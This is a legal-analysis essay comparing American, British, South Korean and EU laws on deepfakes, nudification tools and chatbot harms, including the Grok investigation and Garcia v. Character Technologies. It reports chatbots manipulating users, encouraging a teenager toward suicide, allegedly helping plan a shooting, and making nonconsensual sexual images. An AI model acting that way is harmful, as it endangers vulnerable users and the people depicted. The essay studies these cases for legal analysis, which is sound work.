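### Comparing the routes

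| Route | What the accuser had to show | Result | Time after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | The carrier vouched for a number without checking it | $1 million settlement and stricter checks | 7 months |
| FCC against Kramer | He knowingly used a false number, meaning to defraud or harm | $6 million fine, unpaid | 8 months |
| League against Voice Broadcasting and Life | Nothing in the end, because they settled | A plan to prevent similar calls | 16 months |
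| State prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt, that he tried to deter voters by deception or posed as a candidate | Acquittal | Nearly 17 months |
| League against Kramer | Very little, because he did not respond | $22,500 in damages, which he refuses to pay, and a nationwide injunction | 22 months |

The two FCC cases were the fastest and depended least on what the recording meant. The companies changed their practices, or at least promised to, because they needed to stay in business as carriers and callers. Kramer had less reason to cooperate. None of these cases could have stopped the calls, which were over within about an hour.

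### What telephone rules cannot reach

Rules on caller ID are also easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on deepfakes, because they apply equally to political consultants and insurance scammers. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants challenged the federal ban on robocalls to cell phones. The Supreme Court left the ban in place and struck down only an exception for calls collecting government debts, because the exception depended on what the caller said. New Hampshire's two telephone laws are more open to challenge, since they apply only to political calls. But requiring callers to say who they are interferes with a message much less than requiring a notice that fills the screen.

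A caller can obey such rules and still deceive people. If Kramer had displayed his own number, named himself as the sponsor and offered a working way to opt out, he could probably have sent the same recording to landlines without breaking the federal telephone rules. (New Hampshire's law on the origin of calls might still have applied, because Saint-Marc counted the imitation of Biden as a misrepresentation in itself.) Far fewer people would have believed the call, though, so the rules do deter this kind of hoax by making it hard to disguise the source.

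They don't cover a deepfake that needs no such disguise. Christopher Kohls posted the fake Kamala Harris advertisement as "Mr Reagan," the name he always uses for his satire, and Elon Musk reposted it under his own name. No telephone company carried it as a call. Even the injunction against Kramer has this gap. It bars him nationwide from sending automated election calls that contain a convincingly faked recording of someone who has not agreed to it, but he may still post the same recording on Facebook without violating it.

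## Britain and South Korea, where the First Amendment does not apply

Britain and South Korea have banned several things that American legislatures have not tried to ban or have failed to ban, including making a sexual deepfake in private and posting a labeled election deepfake. Both countries protect free speech, but their judges weigh it against other interests and do not presume that a content-based law is invalid.

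In Britain, the main protection for speech is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect "the reputation or rights of others." British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches the Convention, but they cannot strike the Act down. South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down statutes, and has done so to protect speech.

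### The British offenses

In 2015, England and Wales made it a crime to share a private sexual image, but only if the sharer meant to distress the person shown. According to the barristers' chambers 5KBW, this requirement was an important reason for the low number of prosecutions. Parliament has since replaced that offense and added three more.

| Offense | What the defendant did | In force | Longest prison term |
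|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Intentionally shared a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, someone in an intimate state | January 31, 2024 | 6 months, or 2 years if done to cause distress or for sexual gratification |
| Creating | Intentionally made a fake that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state | February 6, 2026 | 6 months |
| Requesting | Asked for such a fake | February 6, 2026 | 6 months |
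| Supplying a tool | Made, adapted, supplied or offered a generator of such fakes | June 29, 2026 | 3 years |

The sharing offense comes from the *Online Safety Act 2023*, and the creating and requesting offenses from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. For the basic version of each, prosecutors must prove that the person shown did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe otherwise. The court considers any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented. Someone who honestly but carelessly assumes consent is therefore guilty. Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana apply a similar rule to real images, and that rule is open to challenge after *Counterman*.

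Dale, the hypothetical coworker who turned Nina's holiday photograph into a nude, commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act until he posts the picture. In England, making it is already a crime, and so is asking a stranger abroad to make it, even if the stranger never does.

The definition of an "intimate state" includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are bare, covered only by underwear, or visible through wet or transparent clothing. It excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public" other than breastfeeding. Because of that exclusion, the definition does not cover pictures of shirtless politicians, which xAI complains that Minnesota has banned. The exclusion probably also applies to many of the bikini pictures that Grok's users requested, though not those with transparent bikinis.

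In June 2025, Parliament made creating fake intimate images without consent an offense, but it let the government decide when the law would take effect. The law was not yet in force when Grok's users began digitally undressing strangers in photos that winter. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (January 19, 2026), the justice minister Baroness Levitt attributed the delay to the need to prepare for the law's effects. The law came into force on February 6.

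### Does Article 10 protect a maker of fakes?

The government's first draft of the offense of creating deepfake pornography applied only to people who meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or who wanted the image for sexual gratification. The barrister Imogen Sadler writes in *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography* that ministers reportedly thought Article 10 required this limit. Campaigners argued that the offense should depend on consent instead, and the government dropped the draft in January 2025.

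Sadler argues that Article 10 never required proof of motive. In *Müller v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of an artist who exhibited paintings of sex between people and animals. Sadler reasons that if a state may punish art for offending public morals, it may surely punish images that also depict a real person without their consent.

A later case weakens the argument. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the same court narrowly ruled for an artists' association that had exhibited a painting of public figures in sexual poses, with faces taken from newspaper photographs. The court treated the painting as satire, partly because it obviously did not depict reality. The British offense covers only fakes that appear to be photographs, so it would not apply to that painting, but it could apply to a lifelike picture with the same satirical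 purpose.

The final version has no motive requirement, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse." Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in May 2025 that without this defense a challenge under Article 10 would probably succeed (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). He expected the defense to help only a few people, such as undercover police and the makers of genuine satire that is not sexually explicit. Baroness Owen, a Conservative who had campaigned for the law, said ministers had given as examples a realistic picture of someone on the toilet or in boxer shorts.

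Owen thought the defense was unnecessary and that abusers would exploit it. She argued, on the advice of the barrister Lord Pannick, that courts must already interpret statutes to fit the Convention as far as possible, so a satirist could rely on Article 10 directly. Ministers had also said technology companies needed the defense to test whether their models would make such images. Owen replied that companies could use pictures of people who had consented. Baroness Cash, a lifelong free-speech campaigner, had some sympathy with the government's view of Article 10 but thought the defense too broad, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

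Owen's answer on testing is convincing. On satire, the government had good reason to want a defense in the statute itself, but a satirist can learn little from the words "reasonable excuse" about what is allowed. An express exception for satire that is not sexually explicit would have been clearer and harder for abusers to exploit. The government must review the defense within two years.

### The ban on nudification tools

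Britain's law depends mainly on what a tool is for, while Minnesota's depends on whether a user manages to nudify someone with it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a generator as anything that creates fake intimate images of a person or helps someone create them. It can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which should cover a downloadable model. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had made or supplied it for that use. Company directors who consent to the offense are also guilty.

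The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban covers generators "irrespective of whether they are used to generate consensual or non-consensual" images. But suppliers have a defense if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use. A company that sells software for previewing breast reconstruction could, for example, limit sales to clinics and require a record of each patient's consent, whereas under Minnesota's law no precaution would protect it.

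The reasonable-person test works well for a site that advertises undressing women. Grok is a harder case because most people use it for other things. A prosecutor could point to its "Spicy" mode, while xAI would call Grok a general assistant that some users abuse.

In their *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice call the tool ban a strict liability offense. They consider whether it is fair to make suppliers prove that they took precautions, and whether the ban interferes with property. Their analysis doesn't mention freedom of expression, which is the basis of xAI's whole case in Minnesota.

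### Ofcom and Grok

The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the media regulator, enforces these duties. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to cut off payments to a site or block access to it.

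Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026, over the sexual images that Grok was making. Three days later, it noted that X had announced measures to stop this but said the investigation would continue (Ofcom (2026)). Elon Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship," according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Ofcom says it must give any company a full opportunity to respond before it decides, which partly answers Musk's complaint but also slows the case.

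By October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had produced neither a fine nor a finding that X broke the law. The regulator had discovered that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access and narrowed the case to illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualized images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. No decision had been publicly reported by early December.

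Ofcom also could not investigate Grok's separate app and website for producing illegal images, because the Act did not cover images generated that way (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Parliament had written the Act mainly for material that users share with each other. American courts have similar difficulty applying Section 230 to a company whose own software makes the picture. Parliament has started to close the gap. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act will bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content. It will also require companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and to stop people from uploading them again. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require companies to block repeat uploads.

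### South Korea's election ban

South Korea's National Assembly banned election deepfakes in December 2023, and the ban took effect in January 2024, about ten weeks before a general election. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may make or distribute AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning that are hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, roughly $35,000. Outside that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

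South Korea's ban applies in the final 90 days before an election, even if the fake is harmless, isn't meant to deceive, is labeled as AI-generated, or was made with the consent of the person shown. Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used a realistic AI avatar of him before he won the presidency in 2022, and the law now forbids this during those 90 days. The ban avoids the viewpoint discrimination that judges found in California and Montana by covering flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, which means it prohibits far more speech.

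South Korea's National Election Commission counted 388 violations before the 2024 general election and 10,510 before the presidential election of June 2025. For nearly all of them, it asked platforms to delete the material, and it reported only a handful of people for prosecution. The increase probably reflects better and cheaper tools, though the commission may also have searched harder. Either way, a maximum sentence of seven years did not stop people from posting thousands of fakes. The totals don't show how many of them would have deceived anyone.

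A dispute in February 2024 shows the risk to satire. Somebody had rearranged footage of a speech by Yoon, by then president, so that he seemed to confess to ruining the country, and had titled the video as fictional. The state body that reviews online content had it blocked, and police investigated. When critics called the video satire, the president's office replied that copies without the "fictional" label were spreading. The Harris parody also lost its label when Musk reposted it. Because the Yoon video was made by ordinary editing, the new deepfake ban did not cover it, and officials had to rely on other laws.

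South Korea's Constitutional Court doesn't appear to have ruled on the ban on election deepfakes, but in 2010 it struck down a broader law against spreading false information to harm the public interest. Prosecutors had used that law to charge a blogger known as Minerva, who posted gloomy economic forecasts. The court held that the meaning of "the public interest" was too unclear. So vagueness can defeat a speech law in South Korea too, although the deepfake ban is much more precise.

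### South Korea's ban on watching sexual deepfakes

Since 2020, South Korea had punished people who made sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them. In the summer of 2024, the public learned of Telegram chat rooms, many organized by school, in which users traded fakes of classmates and teachers. That September the National Assembly passed a bill, with no votes against, that removed the requirement of an intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence for making a fake to seven years. The bill also made buying, keeping or watching one a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

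A committee of South Korea's National Assembly had limited the crime of keeping or watching banned deepfakes to people who did so "knowingly." The Assembly deleted the word after critics warned that offenders would claim ignorance. The change may matter less than either side thought, because South Korean criminal law generally requires intent, so someone who opens a file without knowing what it contains should still have a defense.

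South Korea's law applies when a person's face, body or voice is altered against their will in a way that could cause sexual desire or shame. This standard covers some humiliating pictures that a list of body parts would miss, but its application is harder to predict than a list's.

South Korean police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. They arrested 682 people in 2024, about 57 for every 100 cases, though one case may involve several suspects. Of those arrested, 548 were teenagers, including 104 under 14, who are too young for criminal punishment. The state body that reviews online content asked for about 23,000 sexual deepfakes to be removed or blocked that year, more than three times as many as in 2023. Police recorded over 1,500 cases in the year from November 2024, so the new law did not quickly reduce reports, though it may have encouraged more victims to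 come forward.

An arrest does not always lead to a conviction, and family courts handle many of the youngest suspects. But adults have received long sentences. The main defendant in a case involving graduates of Seoul National University received a ten-year sentence in October 2024, which an appeals court reduced to nine years.

### Rules that would fail in the United States

Four of these rules would meet specific obstacles in American law.

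| Rule | Obstacle in the United States |
|---|---|
| South Korea bans realistic campaign deepfakes for 90 days, even with a label | Judges in California and Hawaii rejected milder laws under strict scrutiny |
| South Korea punishes keeping or watching a sexual deepfake of an adult | *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home |
| British defendants must prove a reasonable excuse | In *Free Speech Coalition*, Kennedy warned against making speakers prove that their speech is lawful |
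| Britain requires platforms to remove intimate images and block new copies | Section 230 stops states from doing this, and a federal law could face a First Amendment challenge |

American prosecutors could try to get around *Stanley* by arguing, as Ohio did in *Osborne*, that buyers and viewers sustain a market that hurts real people. The chat rooms partly support that argument, because their members encouraged each other to make more.

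### Problems that remain

Even without the First Amendment, legislators have to define a realistic fake, decide how careful a person must be about consent, and decide what to do about satire. If Dale prints "AI-generated" across his picture of Nina, he can argue in England, as in the United States, that it no longer appears to be a photograph. Britain leaves these questions largely to the courts, which have had little time to interpret the new offenses.

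Enforcement also remains difficult. The charity Refuge found in 2023 that only 4% of offenders in recorded cases of image-based abuse in Britain were charged, according to figures Owen gave the Lords. That is far below South Korea's ratio of arrests to cases, but a charge comes later than an arrest, and the British figure mostly covers real images and predates the new offenses. Removing the intent requirement should help prosecutors when they know who the offender is, but the law firm DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) identifies anonymity as the bigger challenge.

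South Korean police at first suspended the Seoul National University investigation because they could not identify the people behind the Telegram accounts, and an activist journalist later went undercover to help find them. Telegram began giving South Korean police user data in late 2024, after French authorities arrested its founder. That cooperation probably did more to identify offenders than longer sentences could.

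Foreign nudify services can avoid British fines much as they avoid American ones. Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which runs the site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom). Neither penalty was for making fake nudes, and the company had already blocked British users. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, says fines are particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no British assets. It suggests letting courts block a site or cut off its income for nonpayment alone. Ofcom cannot now get such an order if the site has stopped serving Britain, even though the site could easily return.

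The ages in South Korea's arrest figures raise a different problem. A maximum sentence of seven years does little to deter 13-year-olds, because courts cannot send them to prison, and prosecuting older teenagers may do them lasting damage without removing any images. Britain's ban on the tools could work better with this group if it makes the apps harder for pupils to find.

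## Laws on AI harms that are harder to define

In a deepfake case, the court can usually look at the picture or play the recording. For other AI harms, no single piece of evidence shows the harm so directly. A chatbot may manipulate someone over months of conversation in which no single message looks wrong, and instructions that help one user commit a crime may help many others study chemistry. Legislators have still started to write laws about such harms. Some of these laws ban the harm itself, while others require AI companies to take precautions or publish information.

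### Manipulation

A law against manipulation has to distinguish it from persuasion, which is legal and often welcome. It also has to specify whether a company must have intended to manipulate anyone, and how a regulator can prove that a user would otherwise have decided differently.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice the person would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause "significant harm," or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

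The word "purposefully" suggests that the company must intend the manipulation, but the ban also covers systems that only have the effect of distorting behavior. In guidelines published in 2025, which do not bind courts, the European Commission interpreted the ban as not requiring intent, partly because a system can pick up manipulative techniques during training. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by whether the influence is open and respects the person's autonomy. It advises regulators to judge whether harm is significant by factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the victims are.

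Suppose a lonely widower tries to cancel his subscription to a companion app, but the chatbot sends messages begging him to stay, and he pays for another year. The messages look manipulative and changed his decision, but the price of a subscription is probably not significant harm. The case would be stronger if he had spent his savings on the app. A regulator would still have to show that the messages caused him to spend the money, and he might say he spent it because he was lonely and enjoyed the company.

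An American state that defined the offense by its effects would also have a First Amendment problem. Arkansas took a similar approach to social media in a law that would bar designs that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or become addicted, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). In December 2025, a federal judge suspended an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can have harmful effects, finding that it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). The litigation was continuing in October 2026.

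Texas defined the offense by its purpose instead. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. The section is titled "Manipulation of Human Behavior," but it neither defines manipulation nor covers what happened to Walter.

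Minnesota made toolmakers strictly liable for nudified images, while Texas did almost the opposite. Texas prohibits building an AI product in order to encourage suicide, but few companies do that, and one that did would still have several protections. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The law presumes that the company used reasonable care, and the company is not liable for somebody else's misuse of its system. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company that fixes a problem in time avoids a lawsuit, so the public may never hear about the problem.

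Even this cautious law could restrict protected speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. "Encourage" is broader, so an environmental group would seem to violate the Texas law if it made a chatbot that urged people to block a highway next month. The statute bars any reading that would impose a requirement that harms free speech. That clause would probably protect the group, but it gives other developers little guidance about what they may build.

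### Companion chatbots

Emotional harm is even harder to define, because people also grieve over friendships and novels. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, avoids the problem by defining the product instead of the injury. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs." It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some game characters and voice assistants. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may well qualify, since some people use it for company.

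The company that offers the chatbot must:

- tell users that it is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
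- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation of California's companion chatbot law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, but California's was the first with specific protections for young people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

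These duties are much easier to apply than a ban on emotional harm, but they leave gaps. A company that never asks users' ages can say it did not know a particular user was a minor. A company whose sensible protocol fails in one terrible conversation has arguably still obeyed the law.

The duty to prevent suicide content is also open to a First Amendment challenge, because it depends on what the chatbot says. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing *Anna Karenina* with a student, or a child's suicide with a bereaved parent. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on self-harm messages and strike them down. He thinks disclosure rules are more likely to get intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding, so the reminders may be more likely to survive a challenge than the protocol.

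State officials have acted without waiting for new statutes. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from chatbots, accusing Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had asked more than a dozen companies for better safeguards against delusional outputs and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June.

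### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known private lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. According to *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), Sewell asked in their last conversation what would happen if he came home right now, and the chatbot answered, "Please do my sweet king." Neither message mentions suicide, so a filter that checked only for words about self-harm would have missed them.

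His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google, which had helped develop the technology. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent. They asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims.

On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But that right helps the company only if the chatbot's output is speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage." The companies had compared chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI that generates a chatbot's text.)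 She also drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which raised the possibility that a platform makes no expressive choice of its own when it leaves content decisions to AI.

Garcia's lawyers had argued that a speaker must intend to convey a message and that language models have no intentions in the human sense. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that they relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected flag burning. Character Technologies answered that its chatbots produce "pure speech," which requires no proof of intent. This is the better reading of *Johnson*. Courts ask about intent in such cases because burning a flag may or may not express something, whereas a sentence plainly does.

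Conway's treatment of product liability may matter more. She allowed Garcia's claims where they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman, a law professor, objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Lyons similarly argues that the claim was content-based whatever Garcia called it, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words.

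Goldman and Lyons's objection is right when the claim is that the chatbot should have given a different answer, but it is weaker when the claim is about a feature that a court can describe without reading any messages. For example, a tool that lets parents see how long a child spends on the app works the same way whatever the child is discussing. But Garcia would still have had to prove that such a feature would have saved her son, and a jury would probably have needed to read the messages to decide that.

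No jury or appeals court considered any of this. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. Conway's order does not bind other judges, but plaintiffs can cite it.

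### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Critics of the ruling have two main theories about whose speech a chatbot's output is. One is that the output expresses the choices of the people who made the chatbot. In a brief asking Conway to allow an immediate appeal on the question, FIRE (2025) argued that developers shape the output when they train and fine-tune a model, and that users add their own expression through prompts. Barthold compares the developer to a newspaper editor. But an editor can read every article before printing it, while nobody at Character Technologies chose or even saw the words that Sewell read.

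The other theory relies on the listener's rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's right to receive the material. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read Chinese propaganda whatever rights its authors have, they may also read what a language model produces. This theory avoids the question of who is speaking and seems the stronger of the two, but it fits *Garcia* badly. Goldman, who thinks output is obviously speech, was "extremely uncomfortable" about celebrating a right to receive it when the listener was allegedly addicted and used it for self-harm.

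The best argument against Conway's doubt is that if output is not speech, the First Amendment would not prevent a state from ordering chatbots to avoid an embarrassing episode in its history or to refuse to help write petitions. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado that filed a brief supporting Garcia, argued that output should not count as speech, but also that it was too early to dismiss the case without a factual record. A judge could have let the case proceed on the second argument alone, without questioning whether output is speech.

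Companies can still be liable for AI output that counts as speech, because defamation is unprotected whether a person or a machine writes it. In July 2026 Google failed to get a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's case is more like a deepfake case than Garcia's is, because he can point to particular sentences about a particular person.

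### Help with dangerous acts

A law against helping people do dangerous things has to define what counts as help when the same information may be available in a library. It also has to specify how closely the help must relate to a particular crime and what the helper must know about the user's plans.

A 1999 federal law forbids people to "teach or demonstrate" how to make or use bombs and weapons of mass destruction if they intend the lesson to further a federal crime of violence, or know that the student intends this. The law therefore doesn't apply to a chemistry teacher who lacks this intent and knowledge. It usually doesn't apply to an AI company either, because the company rarely knows what the millions of strangers using its model intend.

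Civil suits have tested when a defendant can be liable without such knowledge. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and because a publisher has no duty to check everything an author writes. Tone argues that most chatbot advice deserves the same treatment, because otherwise companies would make their models refuse to answer useful questions about medicine or household chemicals.

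Courts have been less forgiving when the help looked like collaboration. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed a suit against a publisher after a murderer followed its manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals, a concession no AI company is likely to make. Tone similarly distinguishes a stranger who explains how robberies work from one who hears that you plan to rob a particular bank and coaches you through it.

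A chatbot can easily move from explaining to coaching as a conversation continues, and the company may not know this has happened. Two suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise this problem. In one, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband and that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In response to a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

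That answer would be much weaker if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the conversations. Even then, Tone notes, knowledge might not be enough to establish aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for an attack by terrorists who used its site, because the company had failed to act rather than actively helped. A chatbot that writes a plan does more than Twitter did, so courts may not extend that reasoning to AI companies.

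The table applies the three laws described above to four invented cases.

| What the chatbot does | EU manipulation ban | Texas's AI law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begs Walter not to cancel his subscription | Doubtful, because the harm is small | Not covered | Not covered, if Walter knows it is not human |
| Encourages a suicidal teenager, though its developer tried to prevent this | Possibly covered | Not covered | Doubtful, if the company had a suitable protocol |
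| Encourages suicide because its developer designed it to | Covered, if it manipulates users | Covered | Covered, if users can form a relationship with it |
| Helps a man plan a shooting he had already decided on | Not covered | Not covered, unless the developer intended it | Not covered |

The second case is the one that led parents and legislators to demand action, but none of the three laws clearly covers it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the key words in any of them.

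### Duties on developers

Some legislators now regulate how companies manage risk instead of trying to describe the harmful output. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

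Laws like these avoid several of the problems with deepfake laws. Prosecutors only have to show that a company missed a deadline or failed to publish a document, not that a particular output was harmful or what anyone meant by it. The companies are few, rich and easy to find, unlike the owners of nudify sites. Section 230 is no obstacle either, because the duties concern what a company says about its own work.

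The laws still need definitions. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One way a model can contribute to such an incident is by giving "expert-level assistance" in making a biological or chemical weapon. The statute addresses the library problem directly by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. These thresholds make the law precise, but they limit it to disasters and so exclude Sewell Setzer's death and most shootings.

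A company can also comply without being safe, by publishing a weak framework and following it. Illinois's audits should help by letting outsiders check whether a developer did what it promised, though auditors may say less about whether the promise was adequate.

The main constitutional objection to disclosure duties is that they compel speech. Mei writes that challengers can easily portray these duties as the government dictating what a company says. The classic precedent is *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his license plate.

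Recent challenges to social media warnings show how the argument works. In November 2025, a federal judge suspended a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A year later NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York over a similar law. Writing for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) says the state is forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces" by displaying warnings it wrote.

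A safety framework is different because the company writes it, but that may not be enough for a law requiring one to survive a court challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Those platforms also chose their own words, but the court thought the state was forcing them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to estimate whether its model might help a terrorist.

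Incident reports should be the easiest of these duties to defend because they mostly state facts, much like reports of chemical spills, and California's concern disasters rather than opinions. Audits raise less of a speech problem if the auditor writes the report, though a duty to publish it would raise the problem again. The frameworks are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, particularly in California, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds federal judges. States could reduce the risk by requiring a company to describe the tests it runs, but not to give its opinion of how dangerous AI is.

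### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could make many of these arguments irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Texas governor Greg Abbott signed his state's AI law while the bill was pending, and noted in his signing message, from the Texas Office of the Governor, that states ignoring the moratorium could lose substantial federal funds. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

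In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the department has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Meanwhile, New York has opened registration for developers covered by the RAISE Act.

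Congress could override the state laws without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium, for example, would have suspended many of them without creating federal duties for AI companies. Congress could instead adopt a national version of SB 53, which would spare companies from following several sets of rules but would face the same compelled-speech objection.

### How far the lesson from deepfakes applies

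Legislators struggle to ban deepfakes that hardly anyone defends. They will probably find it even harder to ban manipulation by AI, which few people can define, or emotional dependence on AI, which some users want.

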